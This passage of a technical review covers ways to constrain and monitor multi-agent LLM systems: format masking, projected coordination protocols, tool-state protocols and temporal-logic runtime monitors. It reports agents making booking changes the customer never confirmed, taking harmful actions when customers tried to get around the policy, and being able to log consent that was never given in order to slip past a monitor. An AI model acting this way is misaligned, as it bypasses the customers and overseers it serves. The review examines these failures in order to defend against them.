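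Özgü and colleagues estimate the chance that a candidate token will lead to a valid output. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict validity from the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, correcting the probabilities this way made the KL divergence from the target, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, roughly four to five times smaller than with plain masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long, compared with up to 20 times for a method that resamples repeatedly.

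Such a correction restores the model's probabilities but doesn't make its messages true. In the example, A would still request a refund 47% of the time, with an approval number that doesn't exist.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. In much of the later work, researchers attributed this loss to masking and tried to correct the distortion it causes.

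Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, then with a request for a format, then with the same request and a mask that enforced the format. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. There was a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it without the mask. Most formatted answers were shorter than the free-text ones, by a median of 162 tokens, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most.

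Three newer hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored the same or only slightly lower when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML. Instead of doing the calculation, it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem. It did not have this problem with JSON, so the small average effect of masking can hide a severe failure for a particular model and format.

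Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to tool calls, where a correct answer depends partly on its format. A refund request is much closer to a tool call than to a mathematics answer in XML. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested structured messages of this kind on models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main test, three models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, attempted 1,000 simple problems, such as arithmetic and tracking who holds a key. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The effect varied by model, and one became more accurate.

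Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, came to a more favorable conclusion in October. They tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies score a right answer in a broken format:

| Study and task | Format requested | Format enforced | A right answer in a broken format counts as |
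|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, three reasoning tests | 57.3% | 55.7% | Right |
| Ray, simple problems | 19.7% | 11.0% | Right |
| Ray, the same outputs | 12.0% | 11.0% | Wrong |
| Nguyen and colleagues, school mathematics in JSON, Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | Wrong |

The gain in the last row comes largely from outputs that the parser could now read. Without a mask, the parser accepted only 62.6% of that model's answers, and it rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in code fences.

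Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under strict scoring, masking cannot lower expected accuracy. For a valid answer *y* of *T* tokens, let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to *y*. Masking divides by this number at each step:

```
P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)  ≥  P(y)
```

Z_t is never greater than 1, so masking never makes a valid answer less likely. The proof assumes the same prompt and prior reasoning with and without masking. The grammar must also allow the correct answer. If the schema accepts only whole dollars and the right refund is $119.50, masking guarantees a wrong amount.

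This is consistent with the distortion in the refund example. Masking leaves the escalation at 0.10 and raises the valid refund request from 0.09 to 0.90, because all the probability of the invalid messages goes to the refund. Strict scoring does not penalize this because it treats an unreadable message and a readable wrong one as equally bad. The difference matters for a payment agent because B's validator stops the unreadable message, but B may act on the readable one. In Ray's main test, outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

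Another of Ray's results is harder to explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without a mask to enforce the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors were in the duration, as when a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry of 180 minutes.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof implies that masking alone could not have caused this if the mask allowed every correct entry that the validator accepts, so something else must have differed between the two setups. The mask may have imposed a field order or spacing that the model wouldn't have chosen, or the serving software may have contributed. Ray treats the prompt, decoder, schema and serving software as one system and doesn't isolate the cause. The result is weak evidence against masking itself, but a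 good reason to test the whole system for correct content, because monitoring schema validity alone would have shown 100% in both cases.

Accuracy also depends on what the constraint excludes. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish *format constraints*, which fix only the structure, from *validity constraints*, which also rule out impossible answers, and *reasoning constraints*, which restrict how the model reasons. One task was to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely first, enforcing JSON for the answer left its accuracy at 53.6%, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In some cases, a model had correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but written "oya", and the constraint made it restore the missing letter.

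Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped in mathematics, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6 points. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints that fit the target help small models more than large ones. The shop can apply such a constraint by restricting the order field to the customer's own orders. None of these studies covers the largest current models, so they don't show how much a format reduces the performance of an agent built on one.

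### Why a short answer can limit a model

A format can also leave too little room to work out the answer. Suppose B asks A whether money from the customer's account could reach a blocked account through any chain of transfers, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", so the model has to answer with its first token. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0.

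TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length, and a size that grows at most polynomially with that length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The proof builds on an earlier result that such a circuit can simulate one step of a language model with a fixed number of layers. If the grammar allows only finitely many outputs, the model can take only a limited number of steps, so such a circuit can simulate all of them.

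The question about chains of transfers is whether a path connects two points in a network. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that this problem lies outside TC0. If they are right, no model of this type that may write only "yes" or "no" can answer correctly for every network. The limit disappears if the model may write intermediate steps first, because for any step-by-step procedure, some model of fixed depth can carry it out by writing down each intermediate state.

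The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only slowly with that length. It doesn't imply that a model will fail on a network of ten accounts. It also doesn't formally cover A's refund record, because the free-text note makes the number of valid records infinite. In practice, though, the note comes too late to help, because the model has already written "approved". A designer who wants the model to reason in a text field has to put that field before the answer.

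### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Developers can also let the model reason in free text and constrain only the final record. CRANE, a method from Banerjee and colleagues, does this within one output. It leaves the model unconstrained until the model writes an opening marker, such as `<<`, then enforces the grammar until the closing marker and lifts the constraint again. On word problems with variables in place of numbers, one 7-billion-parameter model reached 38% accuracy with CRANE, compared with 29% both when the grammar was enforced from the start and when the model reasoned freely with no grammar. Across nine models, CRANE gained between 2 and 10 points over free reasoning.

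Lee and colleagues used two calls, one to answer freely and one to convert the answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting a model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Ray, who calls the approach "reason free, constrain late", found the same pattern in a small test with four models. Formatting the answer after the model had solved the problem gave 40.7% correct outputs, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

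The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens. Switching to the constrained format within one output added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

Both methods usually leave B with only the final record. If A's reasoning included "I can't find an approval, but these requests normally have one", B doesn't see it. The conversion can also lose information. If A's free answer is "refund order 81 once the approval arrives", a schema without a field for conditions turns it into an unconditional request.

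A could send its reasoning along with the record, but B would then have a long free text that no ordinary program can check. The format would not guarantee that the record follows from the reasoning, and the case of "oya" shows that a model can reason correctly and still write down something else. B's own model could compare the two, but that would add the model to the trusted base. The shop can do better by adding fields for the doubts that matter, such as an approval status that can be "not found" or a condition that must hold before payment. B's software can then refuse to pay while the status is "not found", but this works only if A's model enters that status when it finds no approval.

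## Can the order of messages be guaranteed?

A schema can't stop A from repeating its refund request after B has paid, or from sending it before anyone has looked at the case. The shop needs a rule about order, which it can build into the programs that run the agents, the list of tools given to each model, or a monitor that inspects every action a model chooses.

### One description of the whole exchange

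Suppose the shop wants an employee to approve every refund before B pays. It could write separate programs for A, the employee's screen and B, but the three would have to match exactly. If A waits for a receipt while B waits for an order number, neither ever continues. This is called a deadlock. No algorithm can always tell in advance whether programs that exchange messages over unlimited queues will deadlock.

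Three lines of research avoid this problem by starting from a single description of the exchange. *Session types* describe a conversation much as a programming language's data types describe data. A type might be "send an integer, receive a true-or-false value, stop", and a compiler can check a program against it. Multiparty session types cover all the participants in one global type. In *choreographic programming*, a developer writes one program for the whole group. A line such as "A sends the amount to B" specifies both A's sending and B's receiving. *Message sequence charts*, a standard of the International Telecommunication Union, show each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines.

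Software then derives each participant's part from the global description, a process called *projection*. It keeps only the steps that involve that participant. "A sends the amount to B" becomes "send the amount to B" in A's program and "receive the amount from A" in B's. Since both instructions come from the same line, every send has a matching receive.

The derived part can be the program an agent runs or a standard for judging a program someone else wrote. *Timed Runtime Monitoring for Multiparty Conversations* (2014) describes the second use with Scribble, a protocol language based on session types. A developer writes the global protocol, including any time limits, and Scribble's tools project it into a local protocol for each participant. Other software turns each local protocol into an automaton with clocks, which a monitor uses to detect errors while the system runs. Neykova (2013),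 in *Session Types Go Dynamic or How to Verify Your Python Conversations*, also kept the monitors outside the programs, so developers didn't have to add monitoring code. The shop could put such a monitor in front of a supplier's agent whose code it can't see.

### A coordination language for language-model agents

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, designed a language of this kind for agents that use language models. Apart from the empty program and the semicolon that joins two steps, it has four constructs:

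| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `msg A(x) -> B(y)` | A sends the value of x, and B stores it in y |
| `act A : y = f(x)` | A computes y from x on its own |
| `if c@B then … else …` | B alone decides which branch the group follows |
| `while c@B do … exit …` | B alone decides whether the group repeats the loop or leaves it |

In this language, the shop could write the refund as follows:

```
msg A(order, amount) -> Employee(order, amount)
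act Employee : (approved, reason) = decide(order, amount)
if approved@Employee then {
    msg Employee(order, amount) -> B(order, amount)
    act B : receipt = pay(order, amount)
    msg B(receipt) -> A(answer)
} else {
    msg Employee(reason) -> A(answer)
}
```

An `act` line can stand for a model call, a tool call or a human decision. The language treats all of them as opaque and fixes only the types of their inputs and outputs. For example, `decide` must return a true-or-false value and a text, but the language doesn't specify how the employee reaches the decision. This lets Bollig and colleagues treat the order of messages separately from the quality of a model's output, and they can prove things only about the order.

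The `@Employee` in the third line names the owner of the decision. Only the employee's program evaluates `approved`, so A and B can't evaluate it separately and follow different branches. But they still have to learn which branch the employee chose. Projection therefore adds *control messages*, in which the owner sends its decision to every other participant that appears in either branch. B's derived program looks like this:

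```
receive decision from Employee
if yes:
    receive (order, amount) from Employee
    receipt = pay(order, amount)
    send receipt to A
if no:
    do nothing
```

B pays only if the employee's program has sent a "yes". Control messages carry a reserved type of label that ordinary messages cannot contain, so nothing A's model writes in a text field can be mistaken for one. The duplicate request no longer occurs either, because in each run A's derived program sends one request and B's program pays at most once. But B would still pay twice if someone started the whole workflow twice for order 81.

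Multiparty session types are usually stricter about branches. They require participants outside a decision to behave consistently in every branch, and projection fails if a protocol doesn't meet this condition. Bollig and colleagues' projection works for every workflow in their language, but it requires the extra control messages.

### A result that arrives before its review

Bollig and colleagues use a workflow with four participants to show why control messages matter. A planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. If so, it sends the plan to the reviewer, who sends a critique to an orchestrator. Either way, the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator produces the final summary.

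Each sender has a separate queue to each receiver and doesn't wait for the receiver to read a message. The planner can therefore send the plan to the executor right after sending it to the reviewer. If the executor finishes before the reviewer has opened the plan, the orchestrator has a result but no critique. It cannot tell whether the planner skipped the review or the critique is still on its way.

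If the orchestrator processes whatever arrives first, it takes the result before the critique, an order the workflow doesn't allow. If it always waits for a critique, it waits forever whenever the planner has skipped the review. Since the orchestrator appears in the review branch, projection makes the planner send it the decision, and its derived program becomes:

```
receive decision from Planner
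if review:
    receive critique from Reviewer
receive result from Executor
summary = finalize(critique, result)
```

An early result now stays in its queue until the orchestrator has read the critique. If the planner skipped the review, the orchestrator reads the result directly and uses the default critique, "no review".

Some workflows can't run correctly without such messages. In another of the paper's examples, A tosses a coin and the group repeats a loop as long as the coin shows heads, while B performs one step in each round. A sends B no other messages, so B can't know how many rounds there are unless A tells it each time.

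The control message fixes only the order in which the orchestrator reads its messages. In this workflow the executor never waits for the reviewer, so a critique can change the summary but can't stop the plan. A shop that copied the pattern for refunds could pay the customer before it read the employee's objection. Projection preserves the order the workflow specifies, even if that order is a mistake. In the refund workflow above, payment has to wait for approval because B receives the order number only in the approved branch.

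### What the deadlock-freedom theorem covers

The main guarantee concerns *well-typed* workflows. In these, each value fits the variable that receives it, each action's outputs fit their variables, and each condition uses only variables its owner has. For such a workflow P, the theorem is:

```
For every partial run M of the programs projected from P,
there is a complete run M' that begins with M.
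```

However far each agent has got, all of them can still finish. A companion theorem shows that the complete runs of the derived programs, with the control messages deleted, are exactly the runs the original workflow describes.

The proof is difficult because agents don't move from one step to the next together. The reviewer may still be reading the plan while the executor is working on a later step. Bollig and colleagues prove a "Zipper lemma": agents still in the earlier part can always complete it without conflicting with what the others have already done. They checked all their results in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The Lean proof covers the mathematical definition of projection but not their Python software, ZipperGen, so its code and queues must still be assumed correct.

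The theorem assumes that every loop eventually ends, and it doesn't guarantee that every call returns. If A's model call hangs or the employee never answers, every participant that depends on the answer waits indefinitely. The workflow still counts as deadlock-free, because it could have finished if the answer had come. ZipperGen saves messages and pending human tasks in a database, so it can continue after a restart, but it still has to wait for any missing answer.

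Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. Timeouts would need their own rules about order. For example, if B gives up after an hour and the approval arrives a minute later, the agents need a common rule for deciding whether the refund is still open.

### Workflows that a model plans

The steps of a task aren't always known in advance, so ZipperGen can also have a model write the workflow while the system is running. The model receives the names of the available workers, the actions they can perform and the input values. It returns a global workflow, which ZipperGen checks, projects and runs. By default, the workflow can only be a sequence of the supplied actions, but a developer can allow branches and loops.

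The theorem holds for every well-typed workflow, including these. The model only has to produce one valid global description, whereas if it wrote each agent's program separately, it would have to match every send with a receive in every branch.

Bollig and colleagues tested this on the expression (2−4)×(2+3)+3/(3−x), which the model had to distribute over three calculator agents. When x = 3, the last term divides by zero, and the prompt defined the whole expression as 0 in that case. Six older models, none newer than GPT-4.1, had ten runs each, with up to eight attempts per run. Three never produced a workflow that passed the checks. The other three produced 28 valid workflows in 30 runs. All 28 ran to the end, but only 22 gave the right answer.

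In the six wrong cases, the model had set only the division to zero, which gave −10. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on its first attempt in all ten runs, but four runs still gave the wrong answer. The test is small, but it shows that a correctly coordinated group of agents can compute the wrong result.

A model can also start from a working protocol. In *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026) give the model a multiparty session type and have it write a compatible replacement. Among other requirements, the replacement must be deadlock-free.

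### Offering the model only the legal tools

In a conversation with a customer, the model usually decides which tool to call next, and a workflow that fixes every step would leave it little room. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a Python library that gives such an agent a protocol made of states. The developer marks each tool with the state in which the agent may use it and the state that follows. Sikaroudi's own example is a refund agent:

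| State | What the model can call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Identity check | Verified, or denied if the check fails |
| Verified | Refund proposal | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | Request for a person's decision | Refunded or denied |
| Refunded or denied | Nothing | None |

On every turn, the software sends the model only the tools for the current state. At the start, these include the identity check but not the refund tool. If the model writes a refund call anyway, the software returns an error without running the tool. The model can request the approval, but only a person can give it.

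A legal proposal can still be wrong, since Concordat checks only the type of the amount. In Sikaroudi's example, the employee who approves refunds sees only a question such as "Refund $120?" Unless the shop adds the order number, the employee could approve the right amount on the wrong order.

When a developer defines a protocol, Concordat rejects it unless it meets five conditions:

1. The protocol has at least one final state.
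2. No action is possible in a final state.
3. Every permitted action leads to at least one state.
4. The agent can reach every state from the start.
5. From every state, the agent can reach a final state.

The fifth condition rules out dead ends. As with Bollig and colleagues' theorem, there is always a way to finish, but the model may keep sending messages instead of taking it, or the approver may never answer.

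Concordat also checks agents that extend other agents. Suppose the shop's compliance team writes the refund agent above, and another team extends it with a tool, `instant_refund`, that leads straight from "start" to "refunded". Concordat follows every possible run of the new agent and tracks which states the original could be in at the same point, ignoring actions the original doesn't have. After `instant_refund`, the original would still be in "start" while the new agent is in "refunded", so Concordat rejects the new agent and prints the route it should have taken. The new agent also can't add final states or turn a human decision into an ordinary tool.

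The check compares the states that developers declare and doesn't examine what the tools do. If a developer declared that a new tool stays in "start", the tool would pass even if its code paid out money.

### Confirmation under pressure

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another uses tools and a written policy to serve the customer. The policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Under Concordat, the agent had two states. It could look things up in both but could change the database only in the "confirmed" state. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the agent into that state, and any other customer message moved it back.

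When the simulated customers were cooperative, neither the benchmark's standard agent nor the Concordat agent broke the rule, and with Claude Haiku 5.5 each passed 44 tasks. Sikaroudi then told the customers to be in a hurry. The customer pushed back without saying yes the first time the agent asked for confirmation, and agreed only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
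|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The Concordat agent was bound to score zero, because the same keyword test unlocked its tools and defined an unconfirmed change. The standard agent's violations are more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer's last message before 49 of these changes. In 47 cases the customer clearly pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead". τ-bench missed most of the violations because it compares the final database with the expected one. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks.

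A keyword is also a poor test of consent, because "Yes, but not that one" would make the tools available. The two-state protocol doesn't tie the "yes" to a particular change, so a customer who agrees to a new flight also makes the cancellation tool available until the next customer message. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. For the refund, a button marked "Refund $120 on order 81" would let the software record exactly what the customer agreed to.

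It's unclear whether the Concordat agent completes fewer tasks than the standard agent. With Haiku, it passed seven fewer runs, which could be due to chance (p = 0.17) but could also be a real loss. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking for a clear yes, and with gpt-4.1 the Concordat agent passed two more tasks than the standard one. Since the model and the instructions changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them improved the result.

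The evidence comes from one domain, two models and simulated customers. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, completed only 20 tasks, all with cooperative customers, so the experiment did not measure how often it gives in to pressure.

### Monitors that judge a chosen action

Concordat removes forbidden tools before the model chooses. Most runtime monitors for agents let the model choose from all its tools, compare the chosen call with the rules and the earlier events, and then run it or block it. Developers often write the rules in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. For any order *o*, the shop might use these two:

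```
¬pay(o) W approved(o)           no payment on o before an approval of o
G (pay(o) → F receipt(o))       every payment on o is followed by a receipt
```

W means "unless and until", G means "always" and F means "eventually". Without the order number, an approval of order 80 would permit a payment on order 81.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns rules of this kind into automata that read the agent's calls one by one. If B proposes a payment before an approval, no later event can repair the violation, so the paper's monitor, ContrAgent, blocks the call. The receipt rule is harder to enforce because, like Singh's formula for a promise, it has no deadline. The monitor can only wait, remind the agent at the end of the session and record a failure if no receipt follows.

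A monitor can also check details that a list of tools can't express. One of Xiao and colleagues' example rules limits refunds to $42, and ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even after an approval. ContrAgent can also count calls and block a second refund, but its counters cover only one session. The shop would have to check its payment records to catch a duplicate in a new conversation.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other ways of enforcing procedures in seven customer-service domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

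| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model prevented most violations but also stopped many legitimate tasks. With a weaker agent model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98% because its verdict doesn't depend on the model. As in the Concordat experiment, the rules and the scoring share a source, because Xiao and colleagues built their rules from the benchmark's procedures. A business whose only rules are in an ambiguous handbook would probably get worse results.

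A model may retry a blocked call. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, saw agents do this repeatedly under monitors that gave no guidance. Their monitor returns the rule that the call would break and suggests a permitted next call, such as asking for the approval first. On one set of retail tasks, an agent using Gemma 4 without a monitor succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks. The share was 19% to 21% with three other methods and 40% with MENTOR.

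MENTOR also blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose one rule requires a receipt after every payment and another forbids messages once a case is closed. If B pays and then closes the case before sending a receipt, it hasn't yet broken either rule, but it can no longer satisfy both. ContrAgent checks each rule separately while the agent runs, so it would let B close the case. MENTOR finds such calls in advance by combining the rules into a game between the agent and its environment.

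Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to translate the written manuals into logic, and they don't claim the translation is always correct. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) avoids translation by having people write the rules in terms of the tools and their typed inputs.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks a call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model regenerate part of it. With hosted models, which don't expose all their token probabilities, it asks for a new call instead. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the recorded history within the rules, as long as no other process changes the data the rules refer to. That condition is hard to meet when several agents share a database, since another agent could pay the refund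 between B's check and B's payment.

In retail tests with customers who tried to get around the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. But for rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the history. If the model calls this tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the history still contains an approval and the next call is allowed. Concordat's keyword test is crude, but it checks the customer's own message. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats trustworthy records of each event's origin as a prerequisite for enforcing rules about history. For the refund, the entry that allows B's payment has to come from the approval system, not from A.

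## Can a receiver check a message by recomputing it?

A monitor can stop B from paying the refund before anyone approves it, but it can't verify that the customer paid twice. If A and B can read the same records, A can send the query it ran instead of describing what it found, and B can run the query again and compare the results.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, built an agent language on this idea. Its messages contain operations on a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as typed edges. In the shop's graph, order 81 could be a node with a `paid_by` edge to each payment. A could then report the double charge like this:

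```
agent-A TO agent-B
PERFORMATIVE: INFORM
CONVERSATION: refund-81
OPERATION: TRAVERSE
  FROM: {Order:81}
  VIA: {paid_by}
  DEPTH: 1
  RETURN: SUBGRAPH
RESULT:
  Order:81 -[paid_by]-> Payment:5001
  Order:81 -[paid_by]-> Payment:5002
```

The operation starts at order 81, follows every `paid_by` edge one step and returns the payments it reaches. If A's model had invented the second payment, B's own run would return only the first.

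### Graph operations and their checks

A G2CP message has five parts: a sender, a receiver, a performative, an operation and a context. The context holds the conversation's identifier and the part of the graph that the conversation is about.

There are two kinds of operation. A *traversal* takes a set of starting nodes, a set of edge types, a number of steps and a return format. At each step it adds every node that it can reach along one allowed edge:

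```
T(S, types, 0) = S
T(S, types, h) = T(S ∪ N(S, types), types, h − 1)
```

S is the set of nodes reached so far, and N(S, types) is the set of nodes one allowed edge away from S. The return format determines whether the agent gets everything explored, only the paths, or only the end points. An *update* lists nodes and edges to add to the graph or remove from it.

A can use these operations to support a refund request but not to make one, because paying $120 is neither a traversal nor an update. A would have to send the request in another format, or add a refund node that the payment system acts on.

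G2CP has seven performatives, each of which creates a public commitment of the kind Singh proposed. Ben Khaled and Monticolo specify a check for four of them:

| Performative | What the sender does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| REQUEST | Asks the receiver to run an operation and return the result | The sender reruns the operation and compares results |
| INFORM | Reports the result of an operation | The receiver reruns the operation and confirms that the reported nodes and edges are in the graph |
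| QUERY | Asks whether an operation would return anything | The sender reruns the operation and sees whether the result is empty |
| PROPOSE | Suggests an operation | None; the receiver must confirm or reject it |
| CONFIRM | Endorses the receiver's earlier result | None |
| REJECT | Reports that the receiver's operation broke a constraint | None |
| UPDATE | Orders a change to the graph | The sender queries the changed graph |

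An agent may send PROPOSE only if it believes the operation is relevant, and no observer can test that belief. The condition for INFORM is testable but too weak, because it requires only that everything A reports is in the graph. A could report both payments on order 81 and leave out an earlier refund. B would catch the omission only if it required A's result to equal the one B computes itself.

Each failed check lowers the sender's trust score by 10% of its current value, and a score below 0.5 triggers a review by a person. An agent that starts with a score of 1 would therefore trigger a review on its seventh failed check in a row.

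### From symptoms to a repair

Ben Khaled and Monticolo use G2CP for industrial maintenance. In their main example, a technician reports a grinding noise from a hydraulic press at 1200 rpm, pressure fluctuations and an oil temperature of 85°C, and asks what is wrong and how to fix it.

A language model first extracts the three symptoms from the question. Other software matches each symptom to the most similar node in the graph, provided that the similarity exceeds 0.85. The model then classifies the question as a diagnosis, and a fixed table assigns the edge types `causes` and `indicates` to that class. Finally, the model estimates that the search needs two steps. The dispatcher, the agent that receives users' questions, sends the resulting traversal to a diagnostic agent, which returns three paths:

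| Starting symptom | First edge | Second edge |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure fluctuations | `indicates`, to bearing wear | None |
| Grinding noise | `indicates`, to bearing wear | `located_in`, to bearing B-4521 |
| Hot oil | `causes`, to lubrication failure | `leads_to`, to bearing wear |

All three paths lead to bearing wear. A second traversal starts at that fault and follows edges to repairs, parts and safety protocols. It returns procedure P-205, and a language model writes the answer for the technician. The exchange used 623 tokens. Agents that discussed the same question in free text used 3,124, found two possible procedures and gave only generic advice. A shorter G2CP exchange, about pressure drops in a hydraulic circuit, used 189 tokens, while free text would have used an estimated 1,400 or more.

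The printed result for the press would fail the protocol's check. The request allowed only `causes` and `indicates` edges, but the path from the noise also uses `located_in` and the path from the oil temperature uses `leads_to`. In a correct rerun, the paths from the noise and the pressure would reach bearing wear, but the path from the oil temperature would stop at lubrication failure, and no path would reach bearing B-4521. The repair may still be right, but it doesn't follow from the query as it's supposed to in the example.

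### What a replay establishes

Ben Khaled and Monticolo prove that an operation has only one correct result for a fixed state of the graph, whichever agent runs it. This *determinism* follows from the definition, since a traversal involves no random choice. But their software departs from the definition on large searches, because it stops a traversal of more than two steps after 1,000 nodes and any operation after 30 seconds. Two correct runs can then return different results if they visit nodes in different orders or if one server is busier.

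The *auditability* theorem states that anyone can verify a conclusion by replaying the messages that led to it. The auditor starts from the original graph, applies each update in turn and reruns each traversal on the graph as it stood at that point. The auditor therefore needs a complete log in the right order. For example, if one agent adds an approval and another removes it, the final graph depends on which update came last.

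A successful replay shows that a result follows from the graph, but the graph may be wrong. If the faulty billing code at the shop recorded a second payment that the customer never made, the graph contains two payments, and B's rerun confirms both. In the maintenance system, software proposed more than 1,200 edges between events that often appeared together in past work orders. Technicians reviewed the graph, corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing edges. But a G2CP agent can also propose edges while the system runs, for example after finding an unusual temperature in 15 of 20 failures of a part. Another agent checks whether the new edge has an allowed type, not whether the pattern is real. If the pattern is a coincidence, every later message that relies on the edge still passes replay.

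Replay also doesn't test whether the model chose the right query. If A's model swaps the digits of the order number and queries order 18 instead of 81, B's rerun correctly confirms two payments on order 18. The matching step can also drop part of a question. If no node is similar enough to one of the technician's symptoms, the published algorithm leaves that symptom out, and the traversal gives a correct answer for only the remaining symptoms.

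Replaying the messages also doesn't check the last step, in which a language model turns the graph into text. The model could leave out a safety protocol that the traversal returned, and the messages would still replay perfectly. Ben Khaled and Monticolo's "non-hallucination" theorem is that an auditor can detect any claim that the graph doesn't support. To apply it to an English sentence, someone must first work out which nodes and edges the sentence refers to. Even then, their proof checks only that these occur in the retrieved data, so "P-205 doesn't require a safety lock" could pass because P-205 and the lock both appear there.

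According to the *completeness* theorem, G2CP can express any query answerable through graph traversal and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes an answer from retrieved data. The proof assumes that every such query consists of choosing nodes, following edges and extracting part of the graph. These are the steps of a traversal, so most of the theorem follows from the definition of these queries.

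The proof also combines the results of several messages only by merging them. One test question is which faults affect both of two hydraulic circuits, but merging the two lists gives the faults that affect either. Some agent has to compare the lists, and G2CP has no operation for that. Similarly, if B wants all orders with a payment but no approval, an agent can retrieve the data with traversals but has to remove the approved orders outside the protocol, where replay doesn't cover that step.

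### Results on maintenance questions

Ben Khaled and Monticolo compared G2CP with three other systems on 500 synthetic questions about a hydraulic press. All four could query the same graph and used the same older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

| | Free text | JSON messages | Single agent | G2CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| Tokens per question | 2,847 | 2,134 | 1,456 | 768 |
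| Claims without support in the graph | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Steps that the logs make checkable | 42% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline gain of 34% is relative to the free-text system's score. The gain is 23 percentage points over free text and 16 over the agents that exchanged JSON. The biggest gains came on questions that connect several facts, where G2CP scored 88% and free text scored 52%. The scores on simple lookups were 93% and 89%.

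Tokens in messages between agents fell by 73% compared with free text. This count excludes each model's own reasoning, the question and the final answer, so total token use may have fallen much less. The count is also hard to interpret, because this row lists 1,456 tokens for the single agent even though it has no other agent to message.

The accuracy gain doesn't measure the value of replay. Ben Khaled and Monticolo don't report testing whether a receiver would catch planted false messages, and the single agent's logs were just as checkable as G2CP's. When they removed one feature at a time, the results suggested that much of the gain came from more focused searches. Accuracy fell from 90% to 74% without a limit on the number of steps, matching the accuracy with JSON messages. It fell to 78% without the restriction on edge types and to 82% without explicit node identifiers. The baseline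 agents wrote their own database queries, and their published prompts don't include G2CP's list of edge types for each specialty. A JSON system with the same search rules might have closed part of the gap.

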